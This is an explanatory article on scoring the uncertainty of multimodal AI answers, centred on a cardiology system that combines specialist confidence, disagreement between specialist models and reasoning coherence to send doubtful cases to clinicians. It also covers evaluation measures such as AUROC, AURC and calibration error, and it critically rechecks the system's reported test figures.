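# Estimating the uncertainty of multimodal AI from several signals: confidence in each modality, agreement between models and coherence of reasoning

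## What an uncertainty score is and how it is tested

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that tries to identify which of a system's answers are likely to be wrong. It gives each answer an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Many researchers use the opposite quantity, confidence, which is 1 minus the uncertainty score when scores range from 0 to 1. Estimating uncertainty is harder for multimodal systems, which answer from several kinds of input (modalities) such as text, images, audio or physiological signals, because any of these inputs can introduce a mistake.

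A patient comes to hospital with chest pain. A multimodal system receives an image of the electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), a written ultrasound report and the patient's history, and it answers that the patient is at high risk and needs admission. Someone must accept that answer or send it to a cardiologist for review. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for cases like this one that computes an uncertainty score for each answer and passes the case to a clinician when the score exceeds a threshold.

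In such a case, the system's readings of the different inputs are not equally reliable. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models, all released between February and May 2026, on real cardiology records. The models averaged 86 out of 100 at merging written test reports into one record and 17 at reading ECG images. So the system may summarise the ultrasound report well but misread the ECG, and its final answer can present both with equal confidence. Fluent wording also reveals little about what an answer leaves out. In emergency management, the models' plans averaged 87 for overall clinical quality but covered only 35 per cent of the points that cardiologists had listed as necessary.

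### Where the numbers come from

Multimodal systems generally follow one of two designs. In the first, a single model, typically a vision-language model, processes image and text together. In the second, a specialist model for each modality describes its findings in text, and a language model reasons over those descriptions. Wang and Hu's system uses the second design. In both cases, a model writes the final text, and most uncertainty scores are based on how it generates that text.

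A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens is the probability of the whole answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Longer answers get smaller products regardless of quality, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a language model has by construction. However, some vendors do not expose these probabilities. They also apply to specific wordings, so a model that could write either "atrial fibrillation" or "AF" splits its probability between two names for the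 same diagnosis.

Repeated sampling avoids both problems. When a model chooses tokens with some randomness, it can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Self-consistency is the share of one model's repeated samples that give the same answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) computes it from the most common answer, so if 40 of 50 samples answer atrial fibrillation, the score is 0.8. Ding does not treat this score as a probability, although it looks like one. On a question with four options, the most common answer always has at least a quarter of the samples, even when the model guesses at random.

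Free text is more awkward, since ten samples may contain ten different sentences and no majority to count. Here researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, image or sound so that similar meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the toy embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.8. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, average the similarity over pairs of samples and subtract the result from 1. The score is near 0 when a model keeps giving the same answer in different words.

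Semantic entropy (Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) was an early method of this family. In its simplest form, it groups the samples by meaning, putting two answers together when each implies the other, and computes the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the samples. With natural logarithms, ten samples in one group give 0, and a split of eight and two gives 0.50. Two older methods are the highest token probability (2017) and a 2022 method that prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. Later versions of all three serve as baselines today, for instance in the tests of vision-language models in *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

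Two further signals come from having the model write more than its answer. Many models produce a reasoning chain, the written steps before the answer. Its coherence is how well the steps fit together, which most methods measure as the similarity in meaning between steps. Verbalised confidence is the confidence level a model writes when prompted for one, such as "80% sure". It needs no access to the model's internals, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that it is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities. But it changes with the phrasing of the prompt, and in one comparison Ding could extract a usable figure for only 39 of 50 questions.

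### Ranking and calibration

Ranking and calibration are separate properties of an uncertainty score. A score ranks well if wrong answers get higher uncertainty than correct ones. It is well calibrated if the stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, so that eight in ten answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. The invented figures below show a score that ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated. The last column gives the error rate if the system answers that case and every case above it, and sends the rest to a person.

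| Answer | Correct? | Confidence | Uncertainty score | Error rate among cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 6 | yes | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 7 | no | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| 8 | no | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 9 | no | 0.91 | 0.09 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
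| 10 | no | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in all 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer in the table, so AUROC is 1. A tie would count as half a pair, as in the formula that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses.

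A hospital would more likely look at the last column. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers without sending them to a person, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. In the table, risk stays at zero up to 60 per cent coverage and then climbs to 0.40. The area under the curve (AURC) summarises this in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that for a finite set of answers, the AURC is the mean of the selective risks at each step, which here is 0.113. Even perfect ranking cannot bring it to zero, because full coverage includes all four errors.

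AURC gives more weight to confident errors than AUROC does. If answer 7, which is wrong, had the lowest uncertainty, it would rank ahead of all six correct answers. AUROC would drop to 0.75 and AURC would triple to 0.358. Another order of the same ten answers (four correct, three wrong, two correct, one wrong) also has an AUROC of 0.75, but its AURC is only 0.207. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) treats this heavy weight on confident errors as a defect. It proposes a variant that averages the share of all cases that are both answered and wrong, which comes to 0.14 for both orders. Whether the weight is a defect depends on the user. A hospital that lets the system answer only the tenth of cases it is surest of is concerned with errors at the top of the list, because it sees no other answers.

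Calibration needs other measures. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (bin size / N) × |share correct − average confidence|

With ten bins of equal width, all ten answers in the table fall in the top bin. Their average confidence is 0.945 and 60 per cent of them are correct, so the ECE is 0.345. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For the table, it is 0.336.

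If every answer instead had a confidence of 0.6, an example used in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), the ECE would be 0, because 60 per cent of the answers are correct. The Brier score would be 0.24, which is also better than the table's. But the AUROC would be 0.5, so the score would not help anyone choose which cases to review. The Brier score rewards good ranking to some extent, and only the true probabilities minimise it, but in this example the overconfidence of the table's scores worsens it more than their perfect ranking improves it.

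Researchers disagree about whether to put calibration or the ability to separate right from wrong answers first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration figure beside every benchmark result, and regard AUROC as less useful for deployment. They looked through the technical reports of nine recent model families, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, and found no calibration result in any of them. Yona and colleagues recommend putting separation first. Their position seems stronger when the aim is to pick cases for review, because bad calibration can be repaired if the ranking is good. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Moving the table's top six confidences up to 0.95–1.00 and its bottom four down to 0.00–0.03 cuts the ECE from 0.345 to 0.021 and leaves AUROC at 1. No rescaling can make the constant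 score separate right from wrong answers. Real data rarely separate the two as cleanly as those ten confidences do, and finding the right rescaling requires cases with known answers. Calibration also matters when a clinician reads the score as a probability.

Researchers tend to test uncertainty scores with ranking measures. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers on language models. Of these, 146 test their scores against correctness, and 81 of those report only ranking measures. The reasons are partly technical. Self-consistency can take only as many values as there are samples, and stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC. Scores such as semantic entropy can exceed 1, but ECE requires a number between 0 and 1, so *The Anatomy of Uncertainty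 in LLMs* (2026) converts its scores first. A calibration error computed this way depends partly on the conversion.

In the literature that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC values for factual questions in text cluster between 0.70 and 0.85; semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. They also simulated a well-calibrated system that is wrong a quarter of the time. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of the correct answers. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28 per cent, and it became negligible only from about 0.95. In a hospital, a cardiologist would have to check these correct answers unnecessarily.

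All these measures also depend on judging whether each answer is correct, and studies do this differently. Some require an exact match with a reference answer, while others use a language model to judge whether the meaning agrees. Liang and colleagues object that papers compare results across these different definitions of "correct". Answer length can also distort results. In the tests behind VLM-UQBench, some scores that seemed good at detecting unclear images or questions may have relied on little more than how long the answers were. AUROCs from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

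### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The measures above treat all doubt alike, but an older tradition divides it by source. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the question or the data leave several answers open, for example when the ECG image is too blurred to settle the rhythm or the history fits two diagnoses. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether the model is the right one to trust, for example because its training included few tracings of this kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible. They quote the example of a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or can offer 20 per cent as a best estimate from limited data.

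The standard mathematics starts from a set of plausible models. Total uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of each model's own prediction, and the epistemic part is what remains:

total = average entropy within each model + disagreement between models

Suppose two models are equally plausible and the diagnosis is either A or B. If both models give each diagnosis a probability of 50 per cent, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. The total is also 1 bit if one model gives A a probability of 100 per cent and the other gives B 100 per cent, but in that case it is all epistemic.

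Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use a version of that second case to show that respected definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. The uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that remain plausible, since only two are left. Measurement has not settled the matter. They cite experiments with image classifiers in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice both gave nearly the same information.

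The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is harder to apply to generative models. A chatbot can ask a follow-up question, such as when a patient's pain began, and the reply can remove uncertainty that looked irreducible. Kirchhof and his co-authors think it then becomes subjective whether the earlier uncertainty was aleatoric or epistemic. Researchers also have no practical way to list the plausible versions of a large language model, so they need a substitute. Hamidieh and colleagues count the variation among one model's own samples as aleatoric and its divergence from other vendors' models as epistemic. This is workable, but the labels are imprecise because a model that never learned a fact may also give varied answers, and more training could remove that variation.

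Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the field uses two terms for many distinct quantities. They would choose the measure of uncertainty based on the decision at hand and the loss attached to each outcome. Squared error leads to variance, for instance, and logarithmic loss leads to entropy. VLM-UQBench instead separates uncertainty by whether it comes from the image, the text or a mismatch between them. This division may be the most useful for the chest-pain patient, because each source suggests a remedy: retaking the tracing, rewording the question or handing the case over. Kirchhof and colleagues still find the old terms useful, especially for choosing training data, provided that authors define them each time.

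### Why people combine signals

Each signal can miss errors that another may reveal. If a model misreads an ECG the same way in every sample, its self-consistency is perfect, and only a comparison with something outside the model can expose the mistake. A second model may help, though confident models can also be wrong together. A reasoning chain can be coherent throughout and still rest on a finding that is not in the tracing. A vision-language model can give its answer a high probability while making little use of the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measured this last problem directly and found errors concentrated where both use of the image and answer probability were low, which suggests that the two together would flag errors that either alone would miss. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that earlier surveys had found no single measure that was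 reliable across all tasks and sources of error. For the cardiology case, Wang and colleagues add up confidence in the modalities, agreement between the specialist models and coherence of the reasoning chain.

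## A score built from three signals, step by step

HetMedAgent, a system developed by Wang and colleagues, combines two small specialist models with GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model released by OpenAI in 2024, and sends doubtful cases to a clinician. All three signals come from a single pass through the case, without repeated sampling. Each case takes about 27 seconds and costs about one US cent in GPT-4o fees.

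### From the record to a recommendation

The paper follows one patient, a 75-year-old woman with a one-year history of coronary artery disease. Her record contains a written ultrasound report and an image of her ECG. The system must predict how likely she is to have a cardiovascular admission within 180 days, whether the cause would be heart failure or something else, and whether the stay would last six days or more.

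GPT-4o first acts as coordinator, listing the questions and sending each part of the record to the matching specialist. Its prompt forbids clinical reasoning at this stage. The ultrasound specialist makes a diagnosis from the measurements in the written report, without receiving the ultrasound images, while the ECG specialist works from the ECG image itself. Each was trained on about 10,000 examples, and at 10 million and 46 million parameters, both are tiny by the standards of language models. Each returns a short written finding and a confidence value.

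GPT-4o then receives the patient's history and the two findings, each with its weight, and writes a reasoning chain made up of a summary of the findings, the clinical reasoning and a conclusion. For this patient, the summary lists a left ventricle that relaxes poorly on ultrasound and a normal rhythm on the ECG. GPT-4o puts the chance of admission at 0.4, which counts as low risk because the cut-off is 0.5. It gives heart failure as the likely cause and predicts a short stay. The system computes the uncertainty score and compares it with the threshold for review only after this step, so the score doesn't influence GPT-4o's recommendation, which matters for the test results below.

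### The formulas

A specialist's confidence c is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the L tokens in its finding:

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

The system takes the highest confidence among the specialists and subtracts it from 1:

U_conf = 1 − max c

To measure disagreement, it converts each finding into an embedding with an encoder based on PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text. The conflict between two findings depends on the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

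conflict = 1 − (1 + similarity) / 2

This maps a similarity of 1 to a conflict of 0, and a similarity of −1 to a conflict of 1. U_conflict is the average conflict over all pairs of specialists, so with two specialists it is the conflict between them. Before the comparison, Wang and colleagues shift every embedding towards the average of many other findings to offset habits of phrasing. This makes any two findings look more alike. They tuned the size of the shift but do not report it, although it affects every conflict score.

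The third signal comes from the reasoning chain:

U_coherence = 1 − mean similarity of adjacent steps

Since the prompt demands three steps, this mean covers only two numbers, the similarity of steps one and two and that of steps two and three. The uncertainty score is the plain average of the three signals, and the system escalates the case if it exceeds 0.5:

U = (U_conf + U_conflict + U_coherence) / 3

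The values in this example are invented.

| Signal | Invented values | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | specialists at 0.80 and 0.60 | 1 − 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Conflict | similarity of the findings 0.44 | 1 − 1.44/2 | 0.28 |
| Coherence | step similarities 0.7 and 0.6 | 1 − 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty score U | | (0.20 + 0.28 + 0.35)/3 | 0.277 |

At 0.277, the case goes through without review. The conflict in this example is typical of the real test cases, where conflict averaged 0.279 with a standard deviation of 0.109.

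The weights that GPT-4o receives with the findings are proportional to c × (1 − conflict) and add up to 1. With two specialists, the conflict is the same for both and cancels out, so the weights in the example are 0.80/1.40 = 0.57 and 0.60/1.40 = 0.43. Wang and colleagues describe this step as conflict-aware, but with only two specialists in their main experiment, conflict had no effect on the weights. They leave tests with more than two specialists to future work.

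GPT-4o seems to use the weights. Swapping them between the two specialists lowered average AUROC across the three questions from 0.798 to 0.758, compared with 0.777 when no weights were given. On length of stay, though, the swapped weights did almost as well as the correct ones (0.725 against 0.727) and better than none (0.704). For that question, most of the benefit apparently came from having a number beside each finding, even if it was the wrong number.

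### What the design lets through

Because U_conf uses only the highest confidence, the less confident specialist never affects it. In the example, the second confidence could fall from 0.60 to 0.05 and U would still be 0.277. If the formula used the average confidence instead, U would rise to 0.402. If it used the lowest, U would reach 0.527 and a clinician would see the case. The drop in confidence would still shrink the weight beside the second finding to 0.06, but that is little help when the question depends on that finding. The ECG specialist was also the weaker of the two in testing, where its texts scored 0.717 for similarity to the experts' reference diagnoses, compared with 0.800 for the ultrasound specialist's.

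*OA-MAP* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether knee osteoarthritis will get worse. Its score is also an equally weighted average of three components, with review above 0.5, but its first component averages the uncertainty of all the modalities, while HetMedAgent uses only the most confident one. The third component measures support from published research instead of coherence. In the paper's one worked example, the MRI model's prediction was fairly confident, while the predictions from the X-ray and clinical data models were both close to their decision thresholds. The averaged component was 0.78 and the total 0.579, so the system flagged the case for review. With HetMedAgent's rule, the component would have been 0.45 and the total 0.467, and nobody would have reviewed the case. The choice of rule can therefore change whether a case is reviewed, but the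 example doesn't show that averaging is better, because the paper did not test whether predictions with high scores are wrong more often.

With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, disagreement between HetMedAgent's specialists cannot trigger a review by itself, although Wang and colleagues write in their lay summary that a case goes to a clinician when the system is "uncertain or the specialists disagree". Two unrelated findings, with a similarity of 0, have a conflict of 0.5 and add 0.167 to U. Completely opposed findings add 0.333. If the more confident specialist is at 0.90 and the steps have an average similarity of 0.70, even complete opposition gives (0.10 + 1 + 0.30)/3 = 0.467, which is below the threshold. At the average conflict of 0.279, a review requires something like a best confidence of 0.40 and an average step similarity below 0.38.

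One reason to keep the influence of conflict small is that the two specialists analyze different tests, so their findings can differ in meaning and both be true, like the stiff ventricle and the normal rhythm in the patient above. A formula that gave such differences much weight would escalate many harmless cases. The knee system avoids this problem because all its models predict the same outcome, and it counts conflict only when their predicted labels differ.

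We know little about how well HetMedAgent's conflict score identifies real contradictions. Wang and colleagues tested it on two constructed pairs of findings, one with the same meaning in different words and one with shared words but opposite meanings, and the score distinguished them. They also found that average conflict fell from 0.323 to 0.279 as they replaced weaker specialists with better ones. This change is in the right direction but small compared with the variation between cases.

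The two similarity signals are also on different scales. If a cosine similarity drops by 0.2, conflict rises by 0.1 but U_coherence rises by 0.2. Because the formula weights the signals equally, a given change in similarity counts twice as much between steps as between findings.

The confidence values also have problems. In a finding of ten tokens, nine routine ones with probability 0.98 and a decisive one with probability 0.30 give c = 0.87. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that c reflects certainty about tokens, not clinical correctness. To prevent overconfidence, they also trained both specialists with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the right token from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other tokens. But *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across a range of large-scale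 tasks, smoothing consistently made confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. The paper attributes this to training that holds down the model's top score more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. It studied classifiers, so the size of the effect on a whole written finding is unknown.

### The test results

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 613 cardiovascular cases from 514 patients. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, it escalated 114 of them (18.6 per cent). To find out whether these were the harder cases, the authors compared F1 scores, which measure success at finding one class, such as patients at high risk. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give the formula as

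F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of true positives, FP of false alarms and FN of missed positives. Correct negatives do not appear in it. From this, Wang and colleagues define their own measure, the autonomous-to-intervention F1 ratio:

AIR = F1 on cases not escalated / F1 on escalated cases

For escalated cases, the calculation uses the system's original answers, before any correction by a clinician. If cases were escalated at random, AIR would be about 1.

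Signals were then removed from the score one at a time. All versions in this comparison used a threshold that the system adjusts as cases come in. With this threshold, the full score escalated 97 cases instead of 114. The last column shows the average across the three questions.

| Signals in the score | Escalated | F1 not escalated (admission risk) | F1 escalated (admission risk) | Average AIR |
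|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 97 | 0.890 | 0.543 | 1.679 |
| Without coherence | 84 | 0.876 | 0.585 | 1.533 |
| Without conflict | 81 | 0.850 | 0.598 | 1.460 |
| Without confidence | 76 | 0.822 | 0.608 | 1.389 |
| Confidence alone | 63 | 0.763 | 0.619 | 1.270 |

Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise on 668 public chest X-ray cases, this time deciding whether a patient needed urgent management. This version has only one specialist, so there is no conflict signal. Confidence and coherence together had an AIR of 1.492, compared with 1.351 for confidence alone and 1.251 for coherence alone. They conclude that confidence is the main signal and that the others add complementary information.

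The figures do support that, but AIR is a poor measure of it. F1 depends on how common the positive class is. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly identifies 80 per cent of positives and 90 per cent of negatives. Its F1 is 0.842 when half the cases are positive and 0.593 when a tenth are. If half the cases left with the system were positive and a tenth of the escalated ones were, AIR would be 1.42 even though the classifier performed equally well on both groups. Wang and colleagues report the number of positives only for the whole test set. AIR also has no upper limit. A system that escalated a single case, and was wrong about it, would have an infinite AIR however many errors it made on the cases it kept.

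A version's AIR also depends heavily on where its threshold falls. Moving the full score from the fixed threshold to the self-adjusting one raised AIR by 0.211, from 1.468 to 1.679, nearly as much as removing the conflict signal lowered it (0.219). The five versions escalated between 63 and 97 cases, but this difference doesn't fully account for the ablation results. If a score ranks well, a shorter list of escalated cases should contain a higher proportion of errors and so raise AIR, yet the reduced versions had shorter lists and lower AIRs. Comparing all five at the same number of escalated cases would have been much more informative.

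The paper gives neither an AUROC for the uncertainty score nor a risk–coverage curve. Its AUROCs, such as 0.798 for the full system and 0.671 for GPT-4o alone, measure how well the system separates patients by outcome, not how well the score separates right from wrong answers. The paper also omits the error rate among the cases that the system kept. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* describes this rate as potentially useful in medicine because it gives the risk that an accepted prediction is silently wrong.

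Some of the groups are also small. The system computes one score per case and applies it to all three questions, but only the 305 cases with a cardiovascular admission within 180 days have a label for its cause. If the 97 escalated cases were spread evenly, about 48 would have this label, and about 18 of those would be heart failure. The F1 of 0.479 for that group depends on very few cases. Wang and colleagues report that the difference in F1 between escalated and other cases is significant (p < 0.001, Mann–Whitney test). That test compares two lists of values, but each group has only one F1, and they do not explain which values they compared.

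### Do the ablation figures fit together?

If a set of cases is split into two groups, the F1 of the whole set must lie between the F1s of the groups. Its numerator and denominator are the sums of the groups' numerators and denominators, so the overall F1 is a weighted average of the two. With no escalation, F1 for admission risk was 0.844. The full score's figures of 0.890 and 0.543 are consistent with this, but the figures with confidence alone, 0.763 and 0.619, are both below the overall value. This inconsistency appears in five of the fifteen combinations of version and question: admission risk and length of stay without the confidence signal, and all three questions with confidence alone.

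One possible explanation is that the scores are macro F1, the average of the F1s for the positive and negative classes, which can fall outside the range of the two groups' scores. That might explain the smaller gaps, but hardly the largest. Confidence alone escalated 63 of the 613 cases. Even if the system had been right about all 63, removing them could lower the F1 of the remaining 550 only to about 0.8, not to 0.763. Macro F1 has a similar limit here because the two classes are almost equal in size.

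The predictions may also have changed between versions. GPT-4o can answer differently on a new run, so if the authors reran the whole system for each version, every row of the table would describe a different set of decisions. But then the overall F1 for admission risk in the confidence-only run was at most 0.763, at least 0.08 lower than before, which is a large drop for versions that differ only in a score computed after the decision. The table may also contain a mistake. Baygin and colleagues warn that a failed consistency check does not prove an error in the underlying experiment. The case-by-case predictions would settle the matter. Until then, the two affected rows are weak evidence for the claims based on them, that confidence matters most and that it is not enough by itself.

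Where the figures do fit, they contain something more useful than AIR, namely the share of wrong decisions that reached the clinician. The number of errors in a group, FP + FN, equals the denominator of its F1 times (1 − F1). If the predictions stayed the same and F1 refers to one class, it follows that

share of errors escalated = (F1 not escalated − F1 overall) / (F1 not escalated − F1 escalated) × (1 − F1 escalated) / (1 − F1 overall)

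For admission risk with all three signals, this gives 0.133 × 0.457/0.156, or about 39 per cent of the errors in 16 per cent of the cases. Random selection would have caught 16 per cent of the errors. Without coherence, the score catches about 29 per cent of the errors in 14 per cent of the cases. Without conflict, it catches only about 6 per cent in 13 per cent of the cases, which is worse than random selection, even though the AIR for that question looks good at 1.42. For both to be true, the escalated group would have to consist almost entirely of correct negatives, which F1 leaves out. It seems more likely that this row has the same unexplained problem as the other two than that the conflict signal really is that important for admission risk.

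The chest X-ray test is easier to reconstruct because Wang and colleagues report enough detail to recover the counts. The system found 51 of 67 urgent cases. It missed 16 and raised 72 false alarms, for a total of 88 errors.

| Signals in the score | Escalated | AIR | Errors among them (estimate) | Errors per 100 escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and coherence | 85 | 1.492 | 22 | 26 |
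| Confidence alone | 67 | 1.351 | 16 | 24 |
| Coherence alone | 56 | 1.251 | 12 | 21 |

The error rate over all 668 cases was 13 per cent, so each version of the score did better than chance. The full score caught about twice as many errors as a random choice of 85 cases would have, but it left about 66 of the 88 errors without review. Adding coherence to confidence mainly increased the number of cases escalated. The extra 18 cases contained about 6 errors, and the error rate among escalated cases barely changed. These counts are approximate, since no whole numbers reproduce the reported F1s exactly. Averaging over several runs could explain that without any reporting error.

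Wang and colleagues list further limitations. Nearly all the evidence comes from one institution, and only 47 cases involve patients aged 85 or over. The score does not account for how much harm a mistake would do, so equally doubtful answers about a dangerous condition and a mild one are equally likely to be reviewed. The study used correct labels in place of clinicians' feedback, which in practice would contain mistakes and disagreements. Sending patient data to a commercial model raises privacy concerns even after names are removed. Text also may not preserve everything a specialist model has extracted from an image. The ECG specialist's finding is limited to 50 tokens, and neither GPT-4o's reasoning nor the conflict score can use any detail of the tracing that the finding omits.

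## Confidence in what each modality shows

HetMedAgent calculates its confidence in a modality from the token probabilities of a specialist's written finding. Other systems measure how close the model came to a different answer, or they alter the input and check whether the answer changes. These measures respond to different mistakes, and none of them can be used alone to detect that a model has confidently misread an image.

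### From token probabilities to altered inputs

Token probabilities are easiest to interpret when the model has to pick from a fixed list. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, prompt vision-language models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single option label. They take the log-probability z of each label and rescale the values so that they add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

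Token confidence is the highest probability the model assigns to any candidate token. The margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities, is a simple measure of distance from the decision boundary, where the model would switch to another answer. For a yes/no classifier with a cut-off of 0.5, that distance is |p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of "yes".

The measures can disagree. Suppose a model chooses between four heart rhythms and gives them probabilities of 0.48, 0.42, 0.06 and 0.04 for one tracing, and 0.48, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17 for another. Token confidence is the same for both. The first looks less certain by margin (0.06 against 0.30) but more certain by entropy (1.01 against 1.26). A small change to the first tracing could change the answer, while for the second the other three rhythms all remain plausible. A wide margin also doesn't guarantee a correct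 answer on unfamiliar inputs. If a nurse has swapped two electrodes and the training data contained few such tracings, the model can give a wrong answer by a wide margin.

A system can also learn a confidence value for each modality. Liu, Yang and Lu (2026), in *Who Should I Trust?*, do this for a classifier that uses text, audio and video to identify a speaker's intention, such as taunting or asking for help. A small network estimates the average variance v of each modality's features and converts it into a confidence:

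c = exp(−T × log(1 + v))

T is another learned number. With T = 1, a variance of 1 gives a confidence of 0.5 and a variance of 3 gives 0.25. Adding noise to one modality lowered the confidence in that modality. Removing the single-modality confidence weights cut accuracy on one dataset from 74.4 to 70.3 per cent. However, the network had no labels for which modality was reliable and learned whatever weights improved the final classification. The ECE was still 0.160, although that was the lowest of the seven methods compared.

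We can test a model by altering its input in two ways. The first is a change that preserves the meaning, such as a slight rotation of a photograph. The answer should stay the same, so variation is a sign of uncertainty. The second is a change that destroys the information, such as replacing the image with a black rectangle. An unchanged answer is then a cause for concern.

### Why a misreading can have a high probability

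The probability of a word depends on the preceding text as well as on the image. "Normal sinus rhythm" is a stock phrase in ECG reports, and once a model has written "normal sinus", the word "rhythm" is almost certain whatever the tracing shows. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes answers that come almost entirely from such patterns in language. These answers can be fluent, confident and even correct although the image contributed nothing.

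*BTS* (2026) measures the habit directly by running the same model with and without the image, on the same question and the same preceding words. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, called the pointwise mutual information, measures how much the image raised the probability of a word. In an invented example, "normal" has a probability of 0.90 with the tracing and 0.88 without it, so the logarithm is 0.02. "Fibrillation" has a probability of 0.60 with the tracing and 0.05 without it, so the logarithm is 2.48. "Normal" is the more probable answer, but the tracing barely raised its probability.

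This comparison needs one extra text-only pass for each token. It works less well for common findings, because even a correct "normal" gains little from the image if the model would have written it anyway. A model can also depend heavily on an image that it misreads. *Grounded or Guessing?* therefore trains a small classifier on the model's internal states, recorded once with the real image and once with a black one, to estimate whether the answer is correct.

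### Where the uncertainty comes from

VLM-UQBench, from Wang and colleagues, covers three sources of uncertainty, each with its own remedy.

| Source | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Poor image | The tracing is blurred | Retake it |
| Ambiguous question | "Is this good?" | Rephrase it |
| Conflict or mismatch between image and question | The question mentions a change, but the image shows only one tracing | Defer to a person |

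The core of the benchmark comes from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. Each question has ten crowd-sourced answers and reasons why the answers might disagree. From these, the team selected 150 clean cases, 150 with an uncertain image, 150 with an uncertain question and 122 with cross-modal uncertainty. In the last group, 113 cases are ambiguous references, where the question could mean more than one thing in the picture, and the other nine lack the necessary evidence. For many of these, asking "which one?" might work better than deferring. The set has no category for outright contradictions, such as a report that conflicts with a tracing.

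The table gives AUROCs for two of the nine models. Here, unusually, AUROC is the chance that a case with the given source of uncertainty scores higher than a clean one, whether or not the answers are correct. Lexical similarity compares the wording of sampled answers, and BICR is the method from *Grounded or Guessing?*. VL-Uncertainty alters both the image and the question and checks whether the answers stay consistent.

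| Model and source of uncertainty | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity | Probability of the whole answer | BICR | VL-Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, question | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, cross-modal | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, image | 0.81 | 0.82 | not available | not available | 0.51 |
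| Gemini 3.8 Flash, question | 0.83 | 0.85 | not available | not available | 0.62 |
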